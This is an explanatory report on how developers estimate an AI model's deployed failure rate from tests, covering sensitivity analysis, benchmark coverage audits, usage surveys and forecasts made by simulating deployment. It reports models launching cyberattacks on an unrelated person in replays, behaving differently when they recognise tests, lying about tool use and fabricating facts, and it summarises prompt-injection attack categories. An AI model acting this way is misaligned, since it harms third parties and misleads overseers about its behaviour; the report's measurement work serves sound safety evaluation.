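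Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case with simulated tools. They restarted the model from a summary of its work and added to it up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every observed run. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs (exact 95% interval roughly 3% to 31%).

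If the attacks had depended on the model being told that its target was simulated, the added information should have reduced them. A developer therefore can't attribute this failure only to a test looking unreal. When Anthropic investigated several incidents, it also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that does this may behave in real use as it does in simulations. The replay also shows that asking a model what it would consider harmful is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Both findings come from cybersecurity tasks, and Järviniemi and colleagues have no evidence on how far the findings extend to other uses.

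Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed they were real. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models' low attack rates could reflect better alignment or better recognition of tests, and the researchers can't tell which.

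GPT-5.5 also had a rate of 0%, but its reasoning for stopping short of an attack was mainly about practical obstacles. It might fail more often where an attack is easier, even if it never detects that it is being tested.

### Letting the odds of failure differ

Since exchangeability may fail by an unknown amount, an evaluator can calculate the deployed failure rate for a range of possible amounts. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, do this with an "exponential tilt". For a yes-or-no outcome such as failure, the tilt multiplies the odds in every context by the same number, e^η:

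μ₀(x) = e^η × μ₁(x) / (1 − μ₁(x) + e^η × μ₁(x)).

When η = 0, the multiplier is 1 and exchangeability holds. The model fails more often in use than in tests if η is positive, and less often if η is negative. The data contain no information about η.

Suppose the odds are twice as high in use, so e^η = 2. Everyday chat fails 1% of the time in tests, so its deployed rate is 0.02 / 1.01, or 1.98%. Coding rises from 2% to 3.92% and medical advice from 6% to 11.32%. Weighting these rates by their shares of deployment gives

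0.60 × 1.98 + 0.25 × 3.92 + 0.10 × 11.32 = 3.3 points.

The table repeats the calculation for other multipliers. The last column adds the worst-case range for long tasks with tools, from 0 to 5 points.

| Odds multiplier | Chat | Coding | Medical advice | Contribution of tested contexts | Range for the deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 0.9 points | 0.9% to 5.9% |
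| 1 | 1% | 2% | 6% | 1.7 points | 1.7% to 6.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 8.7% | 2.5 points | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 11.3% | 3.3 points | 3.3% to 8.3% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 9.3% | 24.2% | 7.6 points | 7.6% to 12.6% |

These figures leave out sampling error, which the tilt also magnifies. With 1,000 tests and 1,000 logs, doubling the odds changes the 95% interval for the tested contexts from about 0.8–2.6 points to about 1.5–5.1 points.

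Steingrimsson and colleagues provide a version of the doubly robust estimator for any chosen η. Let m(x) be the outcome model's prediction for tests, b(x) the same prediction after the tilt, and c(x) = 1 − m(x) + e^η × m(x). Then

estimate = mean over logs of b(x) + mean over tests of w(x) × (e^(ηF) / c(x)) × (F − b(x)).

This becomes the ordinary estimator when η = 0. For other values, it converges to the right answer if the outcome model is correct, even when the selection model is wrong. A correct selection model no longer guarantees this when the outcome model is wrong, because the tilt uses the outcome model's predictions and correct weights can't fully make up for their errors.

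The loss matters little when failures are rare. Suppose the weights are right but the outcome model predicts 2% for chat instead of 1%. With doubled odds, the outcome model alone would give 4.5 points, while the tilted estimator gives 3.31 instead of the correct 3.30. Steingrimsson and colleagues also describe a fully doubly robust version, but it requires a fixed equation for the weights, so they can't be estimated with flexible machine learning.

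Using the same multiplier everywhere is an assumption. If the assistant recognised only exam-like medical questions as tests, doubling the odds for medical advice alone would give 2.2 points. A multiplier also leaves a rate of zero at zero, so it can't represent a model that never fails in tests but sometimes fails in use. For a context with no failures in 200 tests, the evaluator could instead apply the multiplier to the upper confidence limit, which is about 1.5%. Doubling the odds would raise that limit to about 3%.

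### Choosing a range for the tilt

Steingrimsson and colleagues set the range of η by taking outside estimates of how common the outcome is in the target population and finding the η that makes the average tilted prediction match each one. They illustrate this with the heart surgery trial that Dahabreh and colleagues used. Their source data came from patients who had declined random assignment and then had surgery, and 18.6% of these patients died within ten years. They assumed that the death rate among trial participants who had surgery was between half and twice that figure. This gave values of η from −0.95 to 1.25, or odds multipliers from about 0.4 to 3.5. The estimated Brier score of their prediction model then ranged from 0.11 to 0.27, so it depended heavily on the assumed death rate.

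An AI developer could estimate the odds multiplier from an earlier model. The earlier assistant failed twice as often as the new one in each tested context, so under exchangeability those contexts would contribute 3.4 points to its deployed failure rate. If they contributed 5 points in graded logs, its odds multiplier was about 1.5. The same multiplier would give 2.5 points for the new assistant. But the new assistant's multiplier may be larger if it is better at recognising tests, so the developer should treat 1.5 as a starting point, not an upper limit.

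Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested provide another range. The results for Qwen3 and QwQ correspond to odds multipliers of about 2.9 and 0.7, which would put the contribution of the assistant's tested contexts between 1.2 and 4.7 points. This range is weakly supported because it rests on two open models, whose failure rates were far higher than the assistant's.

Measurements of awareness are harder to use because they don't measure how much behaviour changes. Suppose a model never fails in the tests it recognises and behaves in the rest as it does in use. If it recognises a random share *a* of the tests in each context, its failure rate in use is its test rate divided by 1 − *a*. The assistant's 1.7 points would become 2.3 if *a* were 26.8%, the highest rate of stated awareness for GPT-5.2, and 7.1 if *a* were 76.0%, the highest rate of reasoning about oversight. With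 the detector's 98.9%, some calculated failure rates would exceed 100%, so that figure sets no useful limit.

The range should also allow for differences unrelated to awareness. Unusually difficult test questions push the multiplier below 1, and leaving out the distractions of real use pushes it above 1. OpenAI's forecasts from real conversations were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the later rates, so a range from half to double could be too narrow even when tests look real.

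If an evaluator and critics can't agree on a range for the multiplier, the evaluator can calculate the value that would change the decision. If the assistant must fail less than 3% of the time, it misses that target once its odds of failure in use are about 1.8 times those in tests, even if long tasks with tools never fail. With a multiplier of 1.5, it meets the target only if those tasks fail less than about 10% of the time, compared with 26% under exchangeability.

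## Surveys of how much of deployment is tested

The worst-case range for the assistant's failure rate is as wide as the untested share of its deployment. The four-context example sets this share at 5%, but a real developer has to measure it. The most direct way is to draw a random sample of logs and ask reviewers to mark each one that doesn't resemble any test. If they mark 50 of 1,000 logs, the estimated untested share is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3.7% to 6.5%. If they mark none of 300, the share is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence.

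To measure how much of deployment is tested, reviewers need the logs and a full list of the tests, but they don't have to grade any failures. They also need a large sample when failures are rare. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's harassment rate is so low that reviewers would have to confirm test coverage of 99.99%, which would take about 30,000 logs, all matched by a test.

No one appears to have published a comparison of the contexts a safety evaluation tests with those that occur in deployment. Usage studies estimate how often different contexts occur, and coverage audits list what benchmarks leave out, but the two rarely describe contexts in the same way.

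### Sources of deployment frequencies

Company logs are the best source because they record what users did. But Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that a handful of labs hold most of them. Outside researchers can use the labs' published analyses, which often address questions the labs chose, or public datasets, which skew towards casual use. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies and the company collected aggregate data for them. An evaluator could use a similar arrangement to find out how many conversations fall in contexts that a benchmark lacks.

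Published figures usually cover only some of a company's products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) samples messages sent up to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that the sample probably underrepresents business and technical use. In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI says that leaving out its education products also understates educational use. Codex is probably the most serious omission for estimating the share of long tasks that use tools, since people give coding agents that kind of work.

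Other studies cover the workplace. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat and found that writing dominated. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT Enterprise messages by task, industry and job title. These figures are difficult to combine with the consumer ones because companies sort conversations differently. According to a comparison in *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic grouped conversations by detailed occupational tasks, Microsoft used a broader list of work activities, and OpenAI reported still broader activities alongside 24 categories of its own. To combine them, an evaluator would also need to know how much traffic each product receives.

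Even a complete set of topic shares wouldn't show how many tasks are long or use tools. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because Claude sessions increasingly consist of long-running tasks. When people used Claude chat or Cowork to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation had 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session with the same kind of output had a single human prompt. A study that recorded only the topic would put both in the same context, although the model worked with far less supervision in Claude Code.

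The mix of uses also changes over time. Anthropic used to sample seven days of conversations for each report and now samples continuously. In the new data, personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An estimate based on one week of logs could therefore give a context far too much weight or almost none. New features change the mix too. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia use rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026.

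Public chat collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M let anyone read individual conversations, so evaluators can define contexts however they like. But their users chose to share their conversations and mostly wrote in English. Studies of particular countries partly correct this imbalance. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses the Australian part of WildChat, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

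The four-country study also shows how unreliable automatic labels can be. Its classifier for the purpose of a conversation (work, coursework or personal) agreed well with human labels, with a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.55 for the user's intent, and just 35% of the items labelled as "expressing" a view or feeling were labelled correctly. OpenAI's first large usage study, which the company summarizes in *How people are using ChatGPT*, relied on automatic labels because researchers did not read users' messages. If only 35% of the items a classifier labelled as long tasks with tools were labelled correctly, a measured share of 10% would contain 3.5 percentage points of real long tasks, and the true share would be 3.5% plus whatever the classifier missed. Checking a few hundred labels by hand would reveal an error this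 large.

### What the coverage audits counted

The broadest audit of safety benchmarks concerns deliberate attacks. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) built a grid of attacks. Its four rows are the attacker's possible targets, which are harmful output, control of the system's tools, private information and disruption of the service. Its six columns are techniques, which include persuasion, disguised text and instructions hidden in outside material such as web pages. The researchers used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and compiled a list of 507 types, including 106 they added because no paper in the collection mentioned them. They then read the documentation of three leading benchmarks and assigned each benchmark's attacks to cells in the grid.

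HarmBench tests four cells, all for harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents with tools, cover the same two other cells, where hidden instructions take control of tools or extract information. Together the three benchmarks reach at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Excluding two cells that HarmBench tests with only a few methods leaves four. Three more public benchmarks added no new cells. None of the six benchmarks tests for service disruption, although one published attack makes models generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens as normal. Companies' private tests may reach other cells, so the audit describes only what is missing from the public benchmarks.

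The same benchmarks cover about 80% of the grid, instead of 25%, if each cell is weighted by its number of attack types. One of the six covered cells contains none of the 507 attack types, so it counts only toward the lower figure. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the number of types in a cell partly reflects how much researchers have studied it. Their choice makes sense for finding neglected threats, but neither figure measures a share of deployment.

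The share of contexts tested can differ greatly from the share of deployment tested. The assistant's tests cover three of four contexts, or 75%, but 95% of deployment. If the developer divided long tasks with tools into ten kinds, the tests would cover only 3 of 13 contexts, or 23%, but still 95% of deployment. If everyday chat were the only untested context, the tests would again cover 75% of contexts, but only 40% of deployment. An empty cell may have no share of deployment. For example, some attacks in the grid require access to a model's weights, which users of a hosted assistant don't have.

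Nobody outside the companies can easily replace the cell counts with real frequencies of deliberate attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and considers building one more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks. Past frequencies could mislead even a company that has them, because attackers can switch to whatever works. An attack absent from last month's logs may become common once somebody publishes instructions, so a list of empty cells is useful even without frequencies.

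Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for gaps using a sparse autoencoder instead of a grid drawn up in advance. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, each labeled with the concept it seems to represent. They ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly each concept was active. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts, but only 314 concepts, about 1%, were missing from all ten. These included concepts about regulatory compliance and about the assistant explaining why it needs more information. Keeping professional boundaries during role-play was among the least represented of the remaining concepts.

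The 1% figure gives every concept equal weight, however often it comes up in deployment, so it doesn't mean that the benchmarks cover 99% of use. A concept also counts as present if it is active in any question, so a suite could include both tool use and long tasks without including a long task that uses tools. The method also can't detect that a concept is missing if the model itself doesn't represent it. A developer could estimate the untested share of deployment directly by running deployment logs through the same autoencoder and calculating what share of them activate concepts, or pairs of concepts, that the tests lack. Somebody would still have to decide which missing concepts could affect failures.

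### Benchmarks compared with real questions

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) came closer to measuring deployment by comparing test questions with real ones. It used 6,070 climate questions from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a French climate chatbot, and 3,083 from the benchmark ClimaQA. A language model labelled each question by topic, user intent and expected form of answer.

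The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than in real use. Climate policy and the energy transition were common topics among users but almost absent from the benchmark. About 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than in real use, where people more often wanted advice or help with writing.

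Transport weights could correct some of this imbalance, but only if they account for more than topic. The differences in intent and form remained when Liu and colleagues compared only the questions about atmospheric science. An evaluator who adjusted only for topic would assume that a model makes mistakes as often in a multiple-choice question about clouds as in several paragraphs about them. Adding intent and form to the features would avoid that assumption but reveal more contexts with no tests. Liu and colleagues report how similar the two sets of questions are overall, but not the share of real questions with no counterpart in the benchmark, so their results don't provide an untested share either.

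They also found that questions on Reddit's climate forums might partly substitute for logs. The mix of topics was similar to that of chatbot questions, with similarity scores of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical proportions. Intent differed more, since users of general chatbots often wanted help with writing. An outside evaluator could therefore use forum questions to estimate the mix of topics, but not the mix of tasks.

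Kaur found a similar gap for two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Their prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, by two measures of text similarity. Most of those questions came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended.

Interviews with benchmark developers suggest why such gaps persist. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks in universities or companies. They often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks, and only one regularly updated them. Those in industry said they evaluated safety with internal tests, attacks by specialist teams, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five people, mostly from the researchers' own networks, can't represent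 the field. But if their experience is typical, audits of public benchmarks reveal little about the tests behind a company's release decisions. A company could measure its untested share from its logs and internal tests, but outsiders often have neither.

### Whether open-ended use has a distribution at all

A more basic objection is that there may be no stable frequencies of use to measure. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) accept that anyone can assign a probability to every possible chatbot input, but deny that this gives a reason to expect future inputs to follow those probabilities. What people type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the workflow around it, and "conversation history alone cannot identify the process governing subsequent user inputs". They argue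 that a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee without a justified link between the tests and future use.

If they are right, the assistant's 5% describes only past logs. The growth of long-running tasks and the effect of OpenAI's image generator both support their point. The objection rules out an unconditional claim that the assistant will fail between 1.7% and 6.7% of the time, but not a claim that it will if the four contexts keep their past shares of use and the test results apply in each tested context. Readers who expect a different mix can substitute their own shares if the developer publishes the failure rate for each context.

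Mukundan and colleagues themselves accept that a bounded workflow may have a defensible distribution. A tool that only summarises discharge letters for one hospital is an example. They want regulators to require explicit limits on tasks, users, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence connecting the tests to those limits. For more open uses, they accept narrower claims based on an analysis of several plausible environments. The assistant's developer could do this by calculating the range for several mixes, ignoring sampling error:

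| Assumed mix | Chat | Coding | Medical advice | Long tasks with tools | Range for the deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past logs | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1.7% to 6.7% |
| More personal use | 70% | 10% | 15% | 5% | 1.8% to 6.8% |
| More use as an agent | 50% | 25% | 10% | 15% | 1.6% to 16.6% |

The tested contexts contribute almost the same amount in all three cases, but the upper bound more than doubles when people use the assistant more as an agent. Because the deployed rate is a weighted average, any blend of these three mixes has an upper bound of at most 16.6%. With no assumption about the mix, the deployed rate can be as high as the rate in the worst context, which is 6% if people use only the tested contexts and up to 100% if they also give the assistant long tasks with tools. Testing those tasks would therefore make the estimate much less sensitive to the mix.

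Developers can also compare their forecasts, including those made from public chats, with what happens after release. Until then, they can monitor the mix of uses and recalculate the range if, say, long tasks with tools exceed 5% of use. None of these replies helps if use changes within a context, for example when people start giving the assistant harder coding jobs.

### How many new tests to run

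If a context's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p after n tests without a failure is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n. Kaur calculates that, at this confidence level, it takes 299 tests without a failure to rule out a rate of 1%, 2,995 to rule out 0.1%, and 29,956 to rule out 0.01%.

Suppose the developer tests a random sample of users' requests for long tasks with tools and sees no failures. The table does not account for sampling error in the other contexts.

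| Clean tests of long tasks with tools | 95% upper limit for those tasks | Highest deployed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.85% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.71% |

The first 30 tests lower the upper bound by 4.5 points, and the next 270 lower it by only about 0.4 more. A small pilot is therefore worth running even when each test is expensive. It would probably also expose a serious problem. If long tasks with tools fail 20% of the time, the chance that all 30 tests would pass is about 0.1%. In 300 tests, the developer would expect about 60 failures, which would put the deployed failure rate between about 2.5% and 3%.

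Repeated or similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. To adjust for this, Kaur divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests made from each template and ρ is the correlation between their results. For 300 tests made from 30 templates, ten from each, a correlation of 0.1 gives a divisor of 1.9, so they count as about 158 independent tests. This would raise the upper limit for long tasks with tools from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur calls this an approximation and recommends using a statistical model of the clusters to calculate the final interval.

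The count of failures also has to use the same unit as the count of tests. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card didn't report how many of those were harmful. We can therefore use it to estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

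Kaur points out that the new tests also have to resemble the real tasks. If users ask for tasks of 200 steps and the new tests stop at 20, the 1% limit applies only to the short tasks, and the longer ones remain untested.

A clean result is also weaker evidence for a low failure rate than its upper limit may suggest. Kaur calculates how strongly clean tests favour a rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. It takes 138 clean tests to double the odds of the lower rate relative to the higher one, 458 to multiply them by 10, and 915 to multiply them by 100. The 300 tests multiply them by only about 4.5. Someone who initially thinks the two rates equally likely, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, would want the factor of 100. Comparing two versions of a model takes even more tests, about 3,700 of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

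Skilled attempts to cause a failure can provide stronger evidence per attempt. In an illustration by Kaur, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign would multiply the odds that the model is safe by nine. All the prompts in that campaign count as one trial, because the attackers base each prompt on the last reply. The result would help a developer decide whether the model has a weakness, but it wouldn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter it.

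The number of representative tests needed also depends on how much of deployment the context makes up. If c is the largest contribution to the deployed rate that the developer will accept from an untested share u, the number of clean tests required is roughly

n ≈ 3 × u / c.

For the assistant, bounding the contribution of long tasks with tools at 0.05 points takes 3 × 0.05 / 0.0005 = 300 tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, suppose one turn in a thousand belongs to a single untested context. Bounding that context's contribution at 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, the same as the measured rate, would take about 35 tests with no violations. A developer who has found a small gap may therefore need far fewer tests to bound its contribution than the roughly 30,000 logs needed to show that no such gap exists.

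## Observations of deployed models checked against forecasts

A failure rate estimated before release is a forecast, and a developer can check it by measuring the same rate after release. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their method, deployment simulation, takes real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and has the new model rewrite the last reply. The forecast is the share of these new replies that fail.

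Suppose the assistant's developer did this with 1,000 random logs from an earlier assistant that could also use tools. About 50 of them would be long tasks with tools, so that context would now be tested. If the simulation reproduced real behaviour, the developer would expect 6 failures in chat, 5 in coding, 6 in medical advice and 10 in long tasks with tools. The forecast would equal the true deployed rate of 2.7%, and the developer wouldn't need an outcome model or transport weights. But if the tools were new, no past log would include them, and the forecast would be about 1.8%.

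### How the forecasts were made

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

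An automatic grader based on GPT-5 judged the last reply in both the simulated and the real conversations. The study therefore tests whether a simulation predicts this grader's results after release. If the grader missed half of all failures in both sets, the forecasts would look just as accurate, but the true failure rates would be twice the measured rates.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the deployed rates.

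### Predicting whether failures will increase

A developer may mainly want to know whether a new model will fail more often than the old one. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual benchmark of difficult prompts, which covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the deployed rate for one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the benchmark did so in 7 (54%).

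With only 13 cases, the exact 95% intervals are wide, ranging from 64% to nearly 100% for the simulation and from 25% to 81% for the prompts. The simulation was right in five cases where the prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Three of those five cases involved extremism, where no model failed on any of the difficult prompts, so those prompts could not show a change. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

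These predictions are based on comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Forecasting the rate itself is harder because such an error remains in the forecast.

### Predicting the rates

Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and deployed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This table shows nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search.

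| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
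| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

A high correlation is easy to get here, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the figures in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, and repeating GPT-5.2's rates for GPT-5.4 would also have given a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

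Williams and colleagues had planned a formal test against this simple baseline. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the test gave no support for the claim that simulation beats the previous model's rates overall. Their test against the difficult prompts used a line fitted to the three earlier models to convert each benchmark score into a deployed rate. The p-values changed as they revised the forecasts and corrected errors:

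| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections made after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Two corrections made the simulation look worse. One fixed a mistake that had weakened the difficult-prompts baseline, and the other replaced a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2 that had favoured the simulation. The researchers say the final result against the difficult-prompts baseline isn't confirmatory. The only forecasts made entirely before release did not significantly beat either baseline.

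The simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The first comparison favors the simulation, because the previous model's rates are by definition off by at least that factor in all 11 categories. A developer also can't tell before release which categories will change that much.

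The simulation is most useful for warning of large changes. It predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, whereas using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have predicted no change. But it can also give false reassurance. Calculator hacking tripled as well, although the simulation predicted that it would almost disappear. The forecasts for the 11 kinds of disallowed content add up to 222 per 100,000, slightly lower than GPT-5.2's total of 242, but GPT-5.4's total in use was 312, a 29% increase.

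### Why the largest errors occurred

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model for different things, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release:

deployed rate / forecast = (deployed rate / rate simulated on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate simulated on GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast).

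The first factor compares the same model on the same kind of conversations in two environments, so it measures a failure of exchangeability. The second compares different conversations with the model and environment held fixed, so it measures covariate shift, the change in the mix of contexts that transport weights correct for. It also includes a smaller effect from the earlier replies in each conversation, which came from GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.4.

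The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Correcting the mix of conversations could therefore have raised the forecast for calculator hacking from 1.7 to at most about 4 per 100,000, but the deployed rate was 35. The simulated environment must account for the remaining factor of at least 8, which better weights would not have fixed. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since corrected this.

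Suppose the assistant's simulated tools never return errors, and this lowers its failure rate on long tasks from 20% to 10%. Long tasks would then contribute 0.5 percentage points to the forecast instead of 1, even if the developer knew exactly how common they were.

Preparing the data can cause similar errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing identifying details from conversations may make the grader wrongly flag facts as fabricated, and may do so more for one model than another. The card also reports "significant biases" in the company's estimates, which appear when OpenAI simulates GPT-5.4 on conversations whose real failure rates it already knows.

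A developer can run that check on the old model before releasing the new one, but the simulation's bias for one model is an unreliable guide to its bias for the next. For GPT-5.2, the simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and the deployed rate was 56.0. Multiplying GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 by 56.0 / 37.6 gives 54.4, much closer to the deployed rate of 63.4. But correcting the forecast for help with non-violent crime in the same way changes it from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the deployed rate of 11.4. Across the nine categories with published figures, the correction brings four forecasts closer to the deployed rate, moves four further away and leaves one unchanged.

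Changes in use still affect failure rates. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions during the same weeks may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

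### Uses that the simulation left out

The forecasts and the deployed rates both exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. They also exclude employees' conversations, Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Agreement between the two therefore provides no direct evidence about any of these.

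If OpenAI recorded the topic and length of business conversations, it could use transport weights to make the consumer conversations match them. This would require exchangeability, meaning that the model behaves the same on average in consumer and business conversations of the same topic and length. Tasks that occur only in business use would remain untested.

New abilities cause a different kind of gap, because past conversations contain only what people asked of the old model with the tools it had. Williams and colleagues warn that new tools, connections to other services or world events could change the mix of requests, and that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden jump in a model's abilities. The four models they studied were closely related and used for similar work in the same product.

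The simulation also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time.

They suggest that later versions could sample more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correct for this with transport weights. Suppose a risky context makes up 0.1% of conversations and the model fails in 1% of them. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about one such failure. If the developer instead used 5,000 of the 100,000 simulations for this context, it would expect 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.02. The context's estimated contribution to the failure rate would be the same on average, but its standard error would fall from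 about 100% of its value to about 14%. The developer would know these weights, provided it could identify the risky context in the logs.

An automated audit searches the simulated conversations for kinds of failure missing from the list of failures. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues established after the model's release that the audit would have found it beforehand. The audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers calculate that it would have found any that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and their evidence for that comes from one fairly common behaviour.

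Some failures will still appear only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find them by having a reasoning model study how users respond.

### Simulating tools

Long tasks that use tools are the hardest to simulate. An agent can read or change files, databases and websites hundreds of times in one session, and the developer can rarely restore them all to their earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

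Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, and an automatic judge could hardly tell the results from real sessions. They tested this simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. It can copy temporary faults from the original session, such as a lost connection, which are worth reproducing because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. But the original session is less helpful when the new model takes a different approach from the old one, which probably happens more often when the new model is much more capable.

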